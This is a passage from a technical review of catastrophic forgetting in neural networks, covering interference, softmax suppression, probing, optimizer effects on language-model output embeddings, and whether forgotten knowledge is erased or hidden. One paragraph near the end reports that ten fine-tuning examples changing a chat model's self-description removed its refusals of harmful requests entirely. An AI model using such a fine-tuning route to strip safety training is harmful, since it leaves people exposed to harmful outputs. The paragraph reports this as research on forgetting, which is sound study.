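Five of the six methods forgot much less when the style changed. The same five forgot less on DomainNet, which already contains pictures from several visual domains. Chen and Zhou found that the representations of different stages formed separate clusters when the styles differed and overlapped otherwise. Their measure of interference among heavily updated weights also fell for four of the five methods when the style changed. This fits the frozen-feature account, in which representations that hardly overlap can cause little interference.

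Part of the improvement arose because redrawn pictures are harder to classify, so accuracy right after each stage was lower and there was less of it to lose. LwF's forgetting halved, but its average accuracy also fell, and MEMO's results were similar. Chen and Zhou answer that forgetting of the first stage alone was also much lower. A more serious limit is that the test pictures had the same styles as the training pictures. The network could therefore tell from a picture's style which stage it came from, and so which small set of classes it could belong to. This brings the problem closer to task-incremental learning, which is far easier than class-incremental learning. A new style may protect old classes partly by supplying this hint, which would be missing if any class could appear in any style.

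L2P had the opposite result, forgetting three times as much and losing 30 points in accuracy. It keeps a large pretrained network frozen and trains only a small set of added inputs, called prompts. Chen and Zhou think that the prompts overfit the unusual styles. All the stages also share those few trainable numbers, so pictures that look very different may still change the same ones. Dissimilar data are less likely to interfere if the network has the capacity to treat them separately.

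The evidence from reinforcement learning is thinner. In a master's dissertation, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2023) trained an agent to navigate a maze, then trained it on an altered version and tested it again on the original. Over 100 trials with mazes of three sizes, similarity by itself had no statistically significant effect on forgetting. In the two smaller sizes, average forgetting was high for both the most similar and the most different mazes, nearly the reverse of a pattern in which forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity.

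This is weak evidence against the peak. Few mazes were at the extremes of similarity, and the results varied widely. Forgetting was measured as the absolute change in the number of steps taken, so an agent that improved on the original maze also counted as having forgotten. The agent stored its knowledge in a table with a separate value for each move at each junction, so the experiment had no equivalent of the angle between feature lists. Damage occurred when training on the new maze overwrote entries that both mazes used. Because the best move at a junction could differ between the mazes, the change was closer to real drift than to a change of inputs.

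### A new coat and a new species

These results allow a prediction for the two standard kinds of virtual drift, although none of the experiments compared them directly. A change of coat colour keeps the same two labels. Any features that a white cat and a black cat share belong to the same correct label, so an update that raises the "cat" score for one tends to raise it for the other. Greater similarity should therefore mostly help, as in the rows below 90 degrees in the table of cats. Forgetting is more likely when the network relies on a feature that indicates one label in the old data and the other in the new, as contrast with the background can. A network that learned to use ears and muzzles in the white stage should forget little, while one that learned to use contrast could later mislabel every white animal. A person can't tell which will happen from how alike the two coats look.

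When a classifier learns a new species, similar features can require different labels. Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier with a fixed representation trains on horses alone, which raises the "horse" score to 5 on horse pictures. If the "horse" row of the readout started at zero and only that row changes, the "horse" score on a cat picture becomes 5 times the cosine between the two representations. With a cosine of 0.6, the cat picture gets a "horse" score of 3. If its "cat" score is 2, the classifier now labels it a horse. With a cosine of 0.2, the "horse" score is only 1, and the classifier still labels the picture correctly. A new species that resembles cats should therefore reduce accuracy on cats more than one the network represents very differently, and photographing the horses in an unusual style might even help preserve that accuracy.

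New data can still cause forgetting when the labels stay the same. Ramasesh and colleagues also trained networks to sort pictures into six broad groups, including medium mammals, small mammals and large carnivores. They then replaced the foxes and porcupines with possums and raccoons, and the hamsters and mice with shrews and squirrels, while keeping the same six labels. Among the four unchanged groups, performance fell most on large carnivores (bears and leopards) and less on vehicles and household objects. The carnivores resembled the new mammals but had a different label. Performance on white cats would probably fall in the same way if the new data included black dogs but no black cats.

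## Which parts of the network forget

The calculation with horses changed only the "horse" row of the readout. Real training changes the "cat" and "dog" rows too, and how much depends on the softmax, the function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k), where z_c = w_c · h

Here h is the representation of the picture and w_c is the row of readout weights for class c. With the logarithmic loss, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is

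p_c − 1 for the correct class, and p_c for every other class

A gradient step raises the correct class's score in proportion to 1 − p_c, where p_c is the probability the network currently gives that class, and lowers every other class's score in proportion to that class's current probability.

### Labels that stop appearing

Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier with a new "horse" output trains only on horses. It gives one horse picture probabilities of 0.5 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.2 for "horse". The gradient step then pushes the "horse" score up with strength 0.8, "cat" down with strength 0.5 and "dog" down with strength 0.3. The "cat" row of the output weights moves by −η · 0.5 · h, where η is the learning rate and h is the horse picture's representation. This changes the "cat" score of a cat picture with representation h′ by −η · 0.5 · (h · h′). With a learning rate of 0.1 and an inner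 product of 0.6, the cat picture's "cat" score falls by 0.03 and its "horse" score rises by 0.048, so the lead of "cat" over "horse" shrinks by 0.078.

During the horse stage, every step lowers the "cat" score because no cat pictures push it back up. *Dealing with Cross-Task Class Discrimination in Online Continual Learning* (2023) traces class-incremental models' bias toward new classes to this imbalance. Replay restores only a few of these upward pushes when the memory is small. In *Bypassing Logits Bias in Online Class-Incremental Learning with a Generative Framework* (2022), models trained with replay still gave much higher scores to the classes they had just learned than to older ones.

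The push weakens as training goes on because, as Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, it is strong only while the network confuses new pictures with old classes. Once the "cat" probability on horse pictures has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, the push on "cat" is 50 times weaker. The push also reaches the layers below the readout, where it moves features away from the directions the old rows use.

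When the coat colour changes, both labels stay in the training data. Black dogs push the "cat" score down, but black cats push it up, so neither label's score falls on every step. The readout can still forget by changing how it weighs the features. The classifier with four animals and two fixed features could forget only in this way, and it still got every white animal wrong.

In task-incremental learning, each stage usually has its own readout, with a softmax over only that stage's labels. Later training therefore doesn't change the weights of the old readouts, but it can still cause errors on old data because it changes the representation those readouts take as input.

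### What probes find behind a failing readout

If later training only reordered the units in the last hidden layer, the old readout would fail, but a new one would work perfectly. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, where they fitted new linear readouts, called probes, to see how much of the measured forgetting is of this harmless kind. They trained an image network on CIFAR-100 in ten stages of ten classes. Accuracy on the first stage fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, but a probe still reached 64.8%. Making the network four times as wide barely changed the final accuracy (21.2%) but raised the probe's accuracy to 70.5%.

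They also probed each block of a network after it had trained on two stages of CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy on the first stage had fallen from about 85% to 64%, but probes on the first five blocks scored within about 1.3 points of their earlier values, and the probe on the last block lost 5.7 points. Ramasesh and colleagues had found that the layers nearest the output change most. By their similarity measure, which is 1 for an unchanged representation, the last block scored 0.22. A representation can therefore change a great deal while keeping most of the information needed for the old labels.

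Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) challenged this optimistic reading in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*. A probe often scores well on a stage before the network has trained on it, because earlier stages taught useful features. They therefore divided the loss by the gain:

relative forgetting = (score after the stage − score later) / (score after the stage − score before the stage)

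Suppose a network's output accuracy rises from 20% to 90% and then falls to 30%, while the accuracy of a probe on its representation rises from 70% to 90% and then falls to 72%. The output loses 60 points and the probe only 18, but these are 86% and 90% of what each had gained. In experiments, a network trained on 19 stages of five classes each lost nearly everything it had gained on each stage except the first few, both in the representation and at the output.

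To explain the exception, Hess and colleagues trained a second network on the same sequence with one stage left out. Right after that stage, the first network's probe score was 12 to 23 points higher than the second's. At the end of the sequence, it was only 0.1 to 2.3 points higher, with errors about as large as the difference itself. Most of what seemed to survive from the early stages could therefore also be learned from the other stages.

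The lost features would also have helped with new problems. Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every stage and fitted a probe to all the copies' representations together. Over the whole training sequence, accuracy on a set of classes outside the sequence rose by 36.5 points for this probe, compared with 24.9 points for a probe on the single network.

### How much replay each part needs

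Replay needs far fewer stored examples to protect the representation than to protect the readout. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) trained image networks in ten stages on three sets of photographs, varying the share of old data kept in memory. They tested both new and pretrained networks. A small memory preserved most of the probe's accuracy, but the gap between the probe's accuracy and the network's own closed only when the memory held nearly all the old data. In pretrained networks, the representation lost almost nothing even with very little replay.

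Their detailed figures come from a harder test, in which they reduced the representation to ten numbers, split CIFAR-100 into four stages and replayed 5% of the old data. The table gives the accuracy lost on earlier stages, in percentage points.

| Setting | Loss in the network's answers | Loss in the probe's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 52.3 | 26.2 |
| Domain-incremental | 46.4 | 35.1 |
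| Task-incremental | 18.5 | 14.9 |

The representation degraded most in the domain-incremental setting, where the labels stay the same. So in a stream where coat colour changes, keeping both labels prevents training from steadily suppressing absent labels, but it doesn't protect the features. The test was probably harsher than a change of coat colour, since each stage seems to have put different kinds of object under the same labels.

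Lanzillotta and colleagues attribute the gap to neural collapse, a late-training pattern in which the representations of all training pictures in a class shrink toward a single point and the points for different classes spread evenly apart. With a small memory, the stored cat pictures collapse especially tightly, while cat pictures outside the memory still vary in many directions. Many boundaries then separate the stored cats from the stored dogs perfectly, and nothing in training favors one that also works for the other cats. To test this, they built simple classifiers from the mean and spread of each class. Accuracy fell when they estimated the means from stored pictures instead of all pictures. When they also estimated the spread from stored pictures, accuracy fell below the network's.

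They also prove that replaying any old data at all keeps old classes from becoming completely inseparable. They measure separability as the squared distance between two class means divided by the total spread within the classes. After long training with replay, it is proportional to

π² / (1 − π)²

where π is the share of a class's representation that behaves as if the network were still training on all its pictures. This guarantee is weak for small memories: the expression equals 1 at π = 0.5 but only 0.012 at π = 0.1. The case for small memories therefore rests on the experiments. Even there, Hess and colleagues found that replaying 20 pictures per class left little knowledge specific to an old stage, once they had subtracted what the other stages taught.

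Without replay, weight decay (a common penalty that pulls weights toward zero) shrinks the part of an old class's signal that current training no longer affects. Each step multiplies that part by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With Lanzillotta and colleagues' settings for CIFAR-100 (η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001), 86% of it would remain after one stage of about 15,600 steps, so this kind of erasure is slow.

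### How a single feature becomes unreadable

A probe gives one score for a whole representation, while Masip and colleagues follow individual features. They treat a feature as a pattern in the input, such as a curved edge, that a layer encodes as a direction in its activations. The activations are then a sum of feature vectors φᵢ, each multiplied by fᵢ, the strength of that pattern in the picture. A layer often encodes more features than it has units, so the vectors can't all be at right angles, and reading one picks up noise from the others. A feature's capacity measures how cleanly a readout can recover it:

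Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

A vector at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two vectors of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart have a capacity of 0.8 each. If later training halves the length of one, its capacity falls to 0.5 and the other's rises to 0.94. Masip and colleagues call the loss of capacity through shrinking "fading" and the loss through turning toward another vector "overlap". If a vector moves without losing capacity, the old readout no longer reads it correctly, but a new readout can recover it.

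To find out which features later training disturbs, they analysed a model with a single output, ŷ = w · Σ fᵢφᵢ, trained with squared error. On average, a step on new data changes a feature vector by

Δφᵢ = −η · (Σⱼ γⱼSᵢⱼ − βᵢ) · w

Here γⱼ = w · φⱼ is how strongly the readout uses feature j, Sᵢⱼ is the average of fᵢfⱼ, and βᵢ is the average of y · fᵢ. The bracket equals the average of (ŷ − y) · fᵢ, so a feature's vector moves when the model's errors on the new data correlate with that feature. If a feature never appears in the new data, its vector doesn't move, except that weight decay can shrink it. The features most at risk, such as the contrast cue in the cat-or-dog example, appear in the new data but indicate a different label there, or none.

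Simulations with 80 features, 20 units and five training stages mostly agreed. When the stages shared no features, the model forgot almost nothing. When they shared all of them, it lost on average 36% of its accuracy on earlier stages if the old features no longer predicted anything, 33% if they predicted the opposite, and 21% if they kept their meaning. In the last case, a probe lost almost no accuracy. Later training had made the vectors about 44% longer, so the old readouts, which were fitted to shorter vectors, became less accurate. Adding layers increased forgetting and caused some even when the stages shared no features.

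Masip and colleagues then looked for the same changes in a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 in five stages of two classes, with a separate readout for each stage. Since the features of a real network are unknown, they estimated them with a crosscoder, a second network that learns one shared list of features from the activations saved after each stage. The five most important features of each stage mostly faded afterwards, while their overlap changed little. A new readout built from the moved feature vectors restored accuracy on the first stage but helped only slightly on the others. When the network had to choose among all ten classes, the features' overlap increased more and they faded less.

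This evidence is preliminary. The crosscoder only approximates the features, and the network was small. The test may also understate what survived, because the rebuilt readout kept the features' original importance, whereas a freshly fitted probe could give a faded feature more weight. In the first stage, which contained dogs and trucks, some of the most important features seemed to respond to grass and asphalt, so part of what faded was a background cue.

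### Output embeddings in language models

A language model is a classifier with one label for every token in its vocabulary. Its readout has one row per token, called the token's output embedding. A model that trains on Korean text rarely meets many of the tokens common in English, so the softmax pushes their scores down just as horses push down "cat". Each push should be tiny, because these tokens have tiny probabilities. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, argue that the Adam optimizer makes the pushes large again. Apart from weight decay, Adam changes a weight by

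Δw = −η · m / (√v + ε)

where m is a running average of the weight's gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. If the gradient keeps the same sign and size, m and √v are nearly equal and the step is close to η, however small the gradient. A steady gradient of 10⁻⁶ gives a step of 0.99η. Absent tokens receive such steady gradients because nothing ever pushes their rows the other way.

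Han and colleagues tested this by training models on 40 million tokens of Korean while freezing one group of weights at a time. They measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on English text and computer code. They sorted weights by √v, a measure of typical gradient size, and compared the output embeddings with the body (all the layers between the input and output embeddings). The table gives the percentage of forgetting that each freeze removed, with the change in how much Korean the model learned in brackets.

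| Model | Output embeddings, smallest gradients | Body, same number of weights | Body, larger gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 31.4 (+5.2) | 11.2 (+7.5) | 56.3 (−40.7) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.7 (+2.0) | 0.4 (+0.2) | 43.8 (−23.8) |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 37.0 (+0.1) | 2.9 (−0.4) | 57.0 (−13.5) |
| OLMo-2-1B | 31.3 (+1.6) | 4.4 (−0.4) | 25.5 (−1.0) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51.0 (+4.4) | 12.3 (−9.4) | 26.8 (−36.3) |

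Freezing the output embeddings with the smallest gradients removed about a third to a half of the forgetting without reducing learning. Freezing the corresponding input embeddings did almost nothing in the four models with separate input and output tables. In Qwen, the two share one table, so the test can't separate their effects.

Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings alone had a similar effect, because it cuts the step for a gradient of 10⁻⁶ to 0.01η. The higher ε removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven models with up to 12 billion weights. An eighth model, Pythia-160M, forgot so much at its best learning rate for Korean that neither method helped, but at a lower rate both removed about 70% of the forgetting. For Pythia-410M, the benefit of a higher ε ranged from 4.6% to 46.6% over six random seeds.

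Forgetting increased with the share of tokens in the old text that were rare in the new data. When Pythia-410M was trained on mathematics, this share was 33.9% and the loss on old text rose by 0.043. The figures were 55.9% and 0.080 for code, and 63.2% and 0.657 for Korean. The Korean runs also used a higher learning rate, and Han and colleagues estimate that this roughly quadrupled the forgetting in those runs. Across models, the rare-token share predicted forgetting less well, with a rank correlation of 0.60.

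### Changes deeper in the network

The title of Han and colleagues' paper attributes forgetting to the output embeddings of absent tokens, but in their results much of it occurs elsewhere. In four of the five models, freezing body weights with larger gradients reduced Korean learning far more than freezing output embeddings did, which suggests that the same weights are involved in both the new learning and part of the forgetting. In OLMo-2, the exception, freezing those body weights removed a quarter of the forgetting with almost no loss of Korean learning. The shares in the table can't be added, since freezing a lower layer also changes what the output embeddings learn.

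Which part of the network matters most for forgetting depends largely on the new data. When Han and colleagues trained on Alpaca, a set of English instructions with few unfamiliar tokens, freezing the whole output table removed only 2.7% of the forgetting in Pythia-410M and 0.3% in Pythia-1.4B. Freezing the feed-forward layers, which transform each token's representation separately, removed 27.9% and 39.7%. With Korean instructions, the higher ε on the output embeddings removed about 30% in both models. Freezing the attention layers, which combine information across tokens, removed 42.7% and 30.2% with almost no harm to learning. Han and colleagues leave open whether attention contributes to forgetting separately from the output embeddings.

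Other studies they cite place forgetting in early attention layers, lower layers or feed-forward layers. They attribute the disagreement mainly to indirect measures, such as how far weights move. Freezing is a better test because it shows whether a change was necessary for the damage, but it can also block repairs. When the two Pythia models were trained on Korean instructions, freezing the whole output table prevented none of the forgetting, apparently because the rows of common tokens had been compensating for the drift of the others. Subtracting the movement shared by the absent tokens' rows once training was over recovered at most 4.6% of the forgetting. Subtracting the rest of their movement made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times worse in models trained on Korean text.

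TinyLlama provides the clearest evidence for damage below the readout. With its output embeddings completely frozen and an ordinary learning rate, the loss on old text still rose by 0.188, compared with 0.355 when everything trained. At ten times that rate, it rose by 5.13, and the model got worse at Korean too. Changes below the output embeddings can therefore cause severe forgetting by themselves. The white and black animals resemble the Alpaca case more than the Korean one because neither label disappears. In a deep classifier trained on them, more of the damage would therefore probably occur below the readout.

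## Whether forgotten knowledge is erased or only hidden

When training on new data makes a network answer old questions wrongly, the old knowledge may be gone, or the network may still store it but no longer use it to produce answers. The probe studies gave mixed evidence. Psychologists have long faced the same question about human memory, and one of their tests also works on networks.

### Savings in relearning

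In 1885 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments on his own memory. He found that relearning material he seemed to have forgotten took less effort than learning it the first time, a difference psychologists call savings. Phil Hetherington and Mark Seidenberg found savings in neural networks in 1989, the year McCloskey and Cohen published their experiments.

The cat-or-dog classifier with two weights retains a little of what it learned about white animals. After the white and black stages, it gives the white cat a score of −0.44, whereas a classifier trained from zero on black animals alone would give it −0.8. Both classify the white cat as a dog, so their accuracy on white animals is the same. But if both then train on the white cat with a learning rate of 0.1, the first labels it correctly after four steps and the second after six.

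*Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) reports that a network needed less retraining each time it returned to an old task, and that by the last few rounds it barely forgot the first task.

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, tested whether a language model relearns a single fact faster because it learned that fact before. Zhou used Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion weights, and 576 invented facts, such as that Myrorak's element is zoridium. One copy of the model learned a fact. Another saw the name and the answer in separate sentences but never together, and another learned a wrong answer to the same question. All the copies then trained on about 3,000 other facts. After the first copy had forgotten much of its advantage, Zhou taught the original fact to each of them.

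The copy that had once learned the fact relearned it fastest. Over the first 16 updates, its log-odds for the right answer rose by an average of 0.177 more than those of the copy that had never seen the name and answer together. Having learned a wrong answer gave no advantage, so familiarity with the question doesn't explain the faster relearning. Relearning took about 0.7 fewer updates than the roughly four that the model needed for a fact it had never seen, a reduction of 18%.

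Forgetting was only partial in this experiment. When relearning began, the copy that had learned the fact still favoured the right answer somewhat more, although the saving remained after Zhou adjusted for this difference. The evidence also comes from a single model.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) measured what remained of forgotten facts without retraining the model on them. It tracked the log-probability that a model gave to a sentence stating each fact as the model learned later ones. For facts that the model had learned from repeated statements but could no longer use to answer any test question, about 69% of the original gain in log-probability remained. Most of the wrong answers named the newest fact.

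### The stability gap

Networks that train with replay show another kind of recovery. In the stability gap, described earlier, accuracy on old stages drops sharply and then partly returns. De Lange and colleagues explain that when the new stage begins, the network already handles the stored examples well, so their gradient is close to zero, while the gradient from the new data is large. The first updates therefore depend almost entirely on the new data. The gradient from the stored examples grows only after those updates have made the network worse on them, as with the white cat in the earlier example of mixed batches.

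The gap widens as the stages become less alike. De Lange and colleagues trained a network with replay on three stages of handwritten digits, each rotated further than the last. Increasing the rotation between stages from 10 to 80 degrees lowered the final average accuracy by 6.6 points. The lowest accuracy on each earlier stage during later training, averaged across those stages, fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

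More replay does not remove the gap. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports a severe drop in performance even when the network trains on an ideal approximation to the loss on all the data. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found the same in agents that learn to keep a pole balanced. The three tasks differed only in how the agent's observations were encoded, and the agents could keep practising every earlier task. With all four learning algorithms, performance on an old task still dropped sharply after at least one switch.

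Pusch and colleagues also tested agents whose weights lay on the straight line between the weights before a training stage and those after it. For two of the four algorithms, these intermediate agents did about as well on the first task as the agents at either end, so the drop came from the path that training took through the weights and was avoidable in principle. For the other two algorithms, performance also dropped sharply along the straight line. A gap can also occur without drift. *Chunking* (2023) found sudden drops when a network moved from one portion of a dataset to another with the same distribution.

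Recovery after the stability gap is weak evidence that old knowledge survives, because replay supplies old data while performance recovers. De Lange and colleagues conclude that the network at least partly relearns what it lost. Showing that the knowledge survived requires recovery without the old data.

### Recovery without the old data

In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) describe an early case of a model recovering forgotten knowledge. They trained a language model with a billion weights on 100 news articles in a fixed order, ten steps per article, and repeated the cycle five times. In the second cycle, the loss on the first article rose until about the sixtieth article and then fell. By the time the first article returned, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten in that cycle. Recovery was stronger in larger models and did not occur when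 the order changed every cycle. However, the model could adapt to the cycle because the old articles kept returning.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found recovery even though the old data never returned. They trained a small transformer on biographies of 4,000 invented people, each with six facts, such as a birthplace and an employer. They randomly split the possible values for each type of fact into two halves, using one half for the 2,000 people in set A and the other for the 2,000 in set B.

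Once the model recalled every fact, Palit and colleagues trained it only on 500 new people. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily. When the answers came only from B's half, recall of B stayed mostly intact, but recall of A fell to 12% within about 50 steps. Recall of A then partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, before declining slowly to 29% after 1,200 steps. They call these three phases collapse, recovery and erosion.

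### One shift for all the old facts

To explain the three phases, they built a much simpler network that stores facts as pairs of a key and a value. The key represents the question and the value is the answer. The key of fact i is

kᵢ = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · eᵢ

where μ is a direction that all keys share, eᵢ is a random direction specific to the fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. Questions about different people's birthplaces, for example, share their wording and differ in the name. The network multiplies the key by a weight matrix to get a hidden state h, scales h to a fixed length (normalization), and passes the result to a readout with one score per answer.

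Suppose the network now trains on n new facts. Let δ_b be the slope of the loss on new fact b with respect to its hidden state, and δ̄ the average of these slopes. The hidden state of an old fact a then moves at the rate

−(1/n) · Σ_b (k_b · k_a) · δ_b ≈ −α · δ̄

The inner product k_b · k_a has the same role as K in the earlier formula for interference. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles, so the inner product is close to α for every pair of facts. Every old hidden state therefore moves in the same direction at about the same speed. Palit and colleagues call this the common shift.

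The shift harms A only if the errors on the new facts push the model toward the same group of answers. Before training on the new people, the model spreads its guesses about them over both halves of the answers, but the right answers are all in B's half, so every error includes a push toward that half. When the new answers came from both halves, the old hidden states still moved together, but the push toward either half was about a tenth as strong.

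This shift hides the facts of A without destroying them. Suppose, using made-up scores, that for a person in A the right birthplace scores 5, the best wrong answer in A's half scores 3, and the best answer in B's half scores 1. If the shift adds 6 to every score in B's half, the best answer there scores 7, and the model outputs it. The right answer still has the highest score in A's half, so subtracting the 6 would make it the model's output again.

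The simulations came close to this. When accuracy on A was lowest, the simple network answered 17% of the questions about A correctly, but it still ranked the right answer above the others in A's half for 93% of them. The transformer answered 12% correctly and ranked the right answer first within A's half for 86%. The shift did little harm to the facts of B because it raised the scores of the answers in B's half by roughly the same amount.

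### How normalization withdraws the shift

Normalization scales a hidden state to a fixed length, so the shift shrinks the part of the state that is specific to one fact. If the shift has length s and the specific part has length σ, normalization leaves the specific part at σ/√(s² + σ²) of the length it would have without the shift. When the two are equally long, this fraction is 0.71. In the simulations, the specific parts of the old facts had shrunk by about a third at the lowest point of the collapse.

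To leading order, the length of the shift changes at the rate

ds/dt = α√d · σ · (σ · m_shared − s · m_own) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here d is the number of hidden units. The margin m_shared measures how strongly the shared direction favours the right answers to the new questions over the model's current guesses, and m_own measures the same for the parts specific to each new fact.

At first m_shared is positive, which starts the shift, but it soon drops to about zero because the shared direction can select the correct half of the answers but not the correct answer within it. Meanwhile m_own is negative, since the model makes confident wrong guesses about people it has never seen. The shift keeps growing because suppressing those guesses lowers the loss. Once the model has learned enough about each new person, m_own becomes positive. The shift now suppresses right answers, so training undoes it.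 The same weights shift old and new hidden states, so undoing the shift also makes the facts of A readable again.

Recovery takes time because each new fact's hidden state has to be corrected separately. A fact's own error enters its state with weight 1/n, where n is the number of new facts, while the part common to all the errors enters every state with weight α. With 128 new facts and α = 0.5, the common part has 64 times the weight. Without normalization, the equation for the shift s reduces to ds/dt = α · m_shared, which has no term that returns the shift toward zero, and in the simulations recall of A never recovered.

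Palit and colleagues checked the timing by training the transformer with five combinations of learning rate and batch size. The collapse reached its lowest point anywhere from step 34 to step 100, but by then the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts. With 125 new people instead of 500, it had learned 89% by that point, so the recovery doesn't begin at a fixed share of new facts. In the simple network, the shift peaked when m_own turned positive, regardless of the number of new facts.

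### Why the slow decline continues

The inner products between keys differ from α by small random amounts, about 0.09 for the 128 dimensions of the simple network. Each new fact therefore also moves each old hidden state in a slightly different way. These movements accumulate as long as the model makes errors on the new facts, and no term in the equations reverses them. When the simple network got a fact from A wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer of a random new fact.

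Palit and colleagues took the simple network's weights and removed the part of the update that acts on the shared direction. This raised recall of A from 17% to 100% when recall was at its lowest. After about 1,000 steps, it raised recall from 55% to 91%, and the remaining 9% was lost to damage specific to individual facts. Removing the shared part at every training step prevented the collapse, but recall after 5,000 steps was 45%, slightly lower than the 51% after ordinary training.

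Replay had a similarly uneven effect. When the simple network kept practising 16 of the 128 old facts, it recalled 50% of the others at the bottom of the collapse, compared with 17% without replay, because the practised facts counteracted the shift. At the end of training, it recalled 62% with replay and 54% without.

### Removing the shift from trained language models

In the transformer, when the team subtracted the average change in the old facts' answer scores, the collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. Keeping only the average change produced a shallower collapse than the real one, followed by a recovery. The average change brings many facts close to failing, and changes specific to each fact then make them fail.

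The team then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, on facts about either invented people or real products whose makers it did not know. They used 422 old facts, of which the model recalled 87% before fine-tuning. For 47 of the 54 it missed, the model ranked the right answer above the other possible answers but below some continuation that wasn't an answer.

They computed the change in each weight matrix in the transformer's layers since fine-tuning began, then subtracted the strongest single direction of that change. This direction accounted for about 15% of the squared size of a typical change. The table gives recall in percent, with and without this edit.

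| New facts | Steps | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, edited | New facts, as trained | New facts, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Subtracting a random direction of the same size changed nothing. The edit uses only the weights before and after fine-tuning, so it can't have retaught the old facts. This makes it stronger evidence than a probe or a relearning test that the old facts survived fine-tuning.

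The edit also lowers recall of the new facts, so it might merely undo some of the training. To check, the team compared edited and unedited models that knew equally many new facts. For real products, when both knew 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the unedited model 73%.

### When recovery fails

With invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered and then eroded, as in the small transformer. With real products, recall kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues attribute this to the hints that a product gives about its maker. The name of a car suggests a carmaker, so the shared direction helps the model choose among the new answers as well as reach the right group. Because the shift keeps lowering the loss, training never reverses it. Yet the edit raised recall from 55% to 79%, so much of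 the knowledge was still there, and a steady decline does not prove erasure.

The explanation for real products is less well supported than the edit itself, because the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways. The team studied only one pretrained model and chose new answers that never began with the same token as an old answer. They call their simple network deliberately extreme and expect recovery through normalization to be weaker on real data.

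The same reasoning suggests that the opposing pushes from black cats and black dogs, described earlier, should largely prevent a shift that favours one label. Training on horses alone should cause such a shift, and nothing would reverse it, since that shift is all the network needs to label horses correctly.

### Recovery through other examples or another prompt

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a retraining test that kept the tested facts out of the retraining data. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions and answers about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

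At each point in training, Zheng and colleagues copied the model, trained the copy for one pass on questions about half of the old facts, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was close to 100% during the first 150 steps and still 96% at the end. Retraining on some facts can't teach a model unrelated facts about other people, so the model must have kept them. The researchers conclude that it had lost "task alignment", the ability to apply its knowledge to the task, and they call such forgetting "spurious".

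Their other example is less conclusive. Ten training examples that changed how a chat model described itself cut its rate of refusing harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals restored it to about 99%. The quick recovery suggests that the earlier safety training had survived, but without a control model that never had such training, we can't tell how much the model relearned from the ten refusals.

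Zheng and colleagues also tried to prevent the loss. Freezing the lowest layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, and replaying 20% of the old data raised it to 77%. Both results are well below the 96% reached in the recovery test. Palit and colleagues suggest that their common shift may be one concrete form of the lost alignment. But further training on the new facts restored much of the old recall in their experiments, and raised it only from about 10% to 20% in Zheng's.

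Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan showed in 2024 that changing the prompt can also bring back abilities that a fine-tuned language model seems to have lost. The prompt doesn't change the weights, so the recovery can't come from further training. But if the prompt contains the answer, the recovery isn't evidence that the knowledge survived fine-tuning.

A prompt's layout can strongly affect whether a model recalls a fact, even one it has just learned. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) reports that a model recalled 78% of newly trained facts when rephrased questions had the same plain layout as the training text, but 30% when the questions were laid out as a chat. A test that used only the chat layout would make many of these facts seem forgotten.

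### Fast suppression and slow loss

A model can also lose access to knowledge much sooner than it loses the knowledge itself. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their output, but for orders of magnitude more steps they could still interpret those rules in the input and use them to predict what came next.

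The team attributes the later loss of the representations to noise in the updates. A steady push moves a weight by an amount proportional to η · t after t steps, where η is the learning rate, while random pushes partly cancel and move it by about η · √t. Reaching a given distance therefore takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. Their measurements fit this explanation, with the number of steps proportional to 1/η for suppression and 1/η² for loss of the representations.

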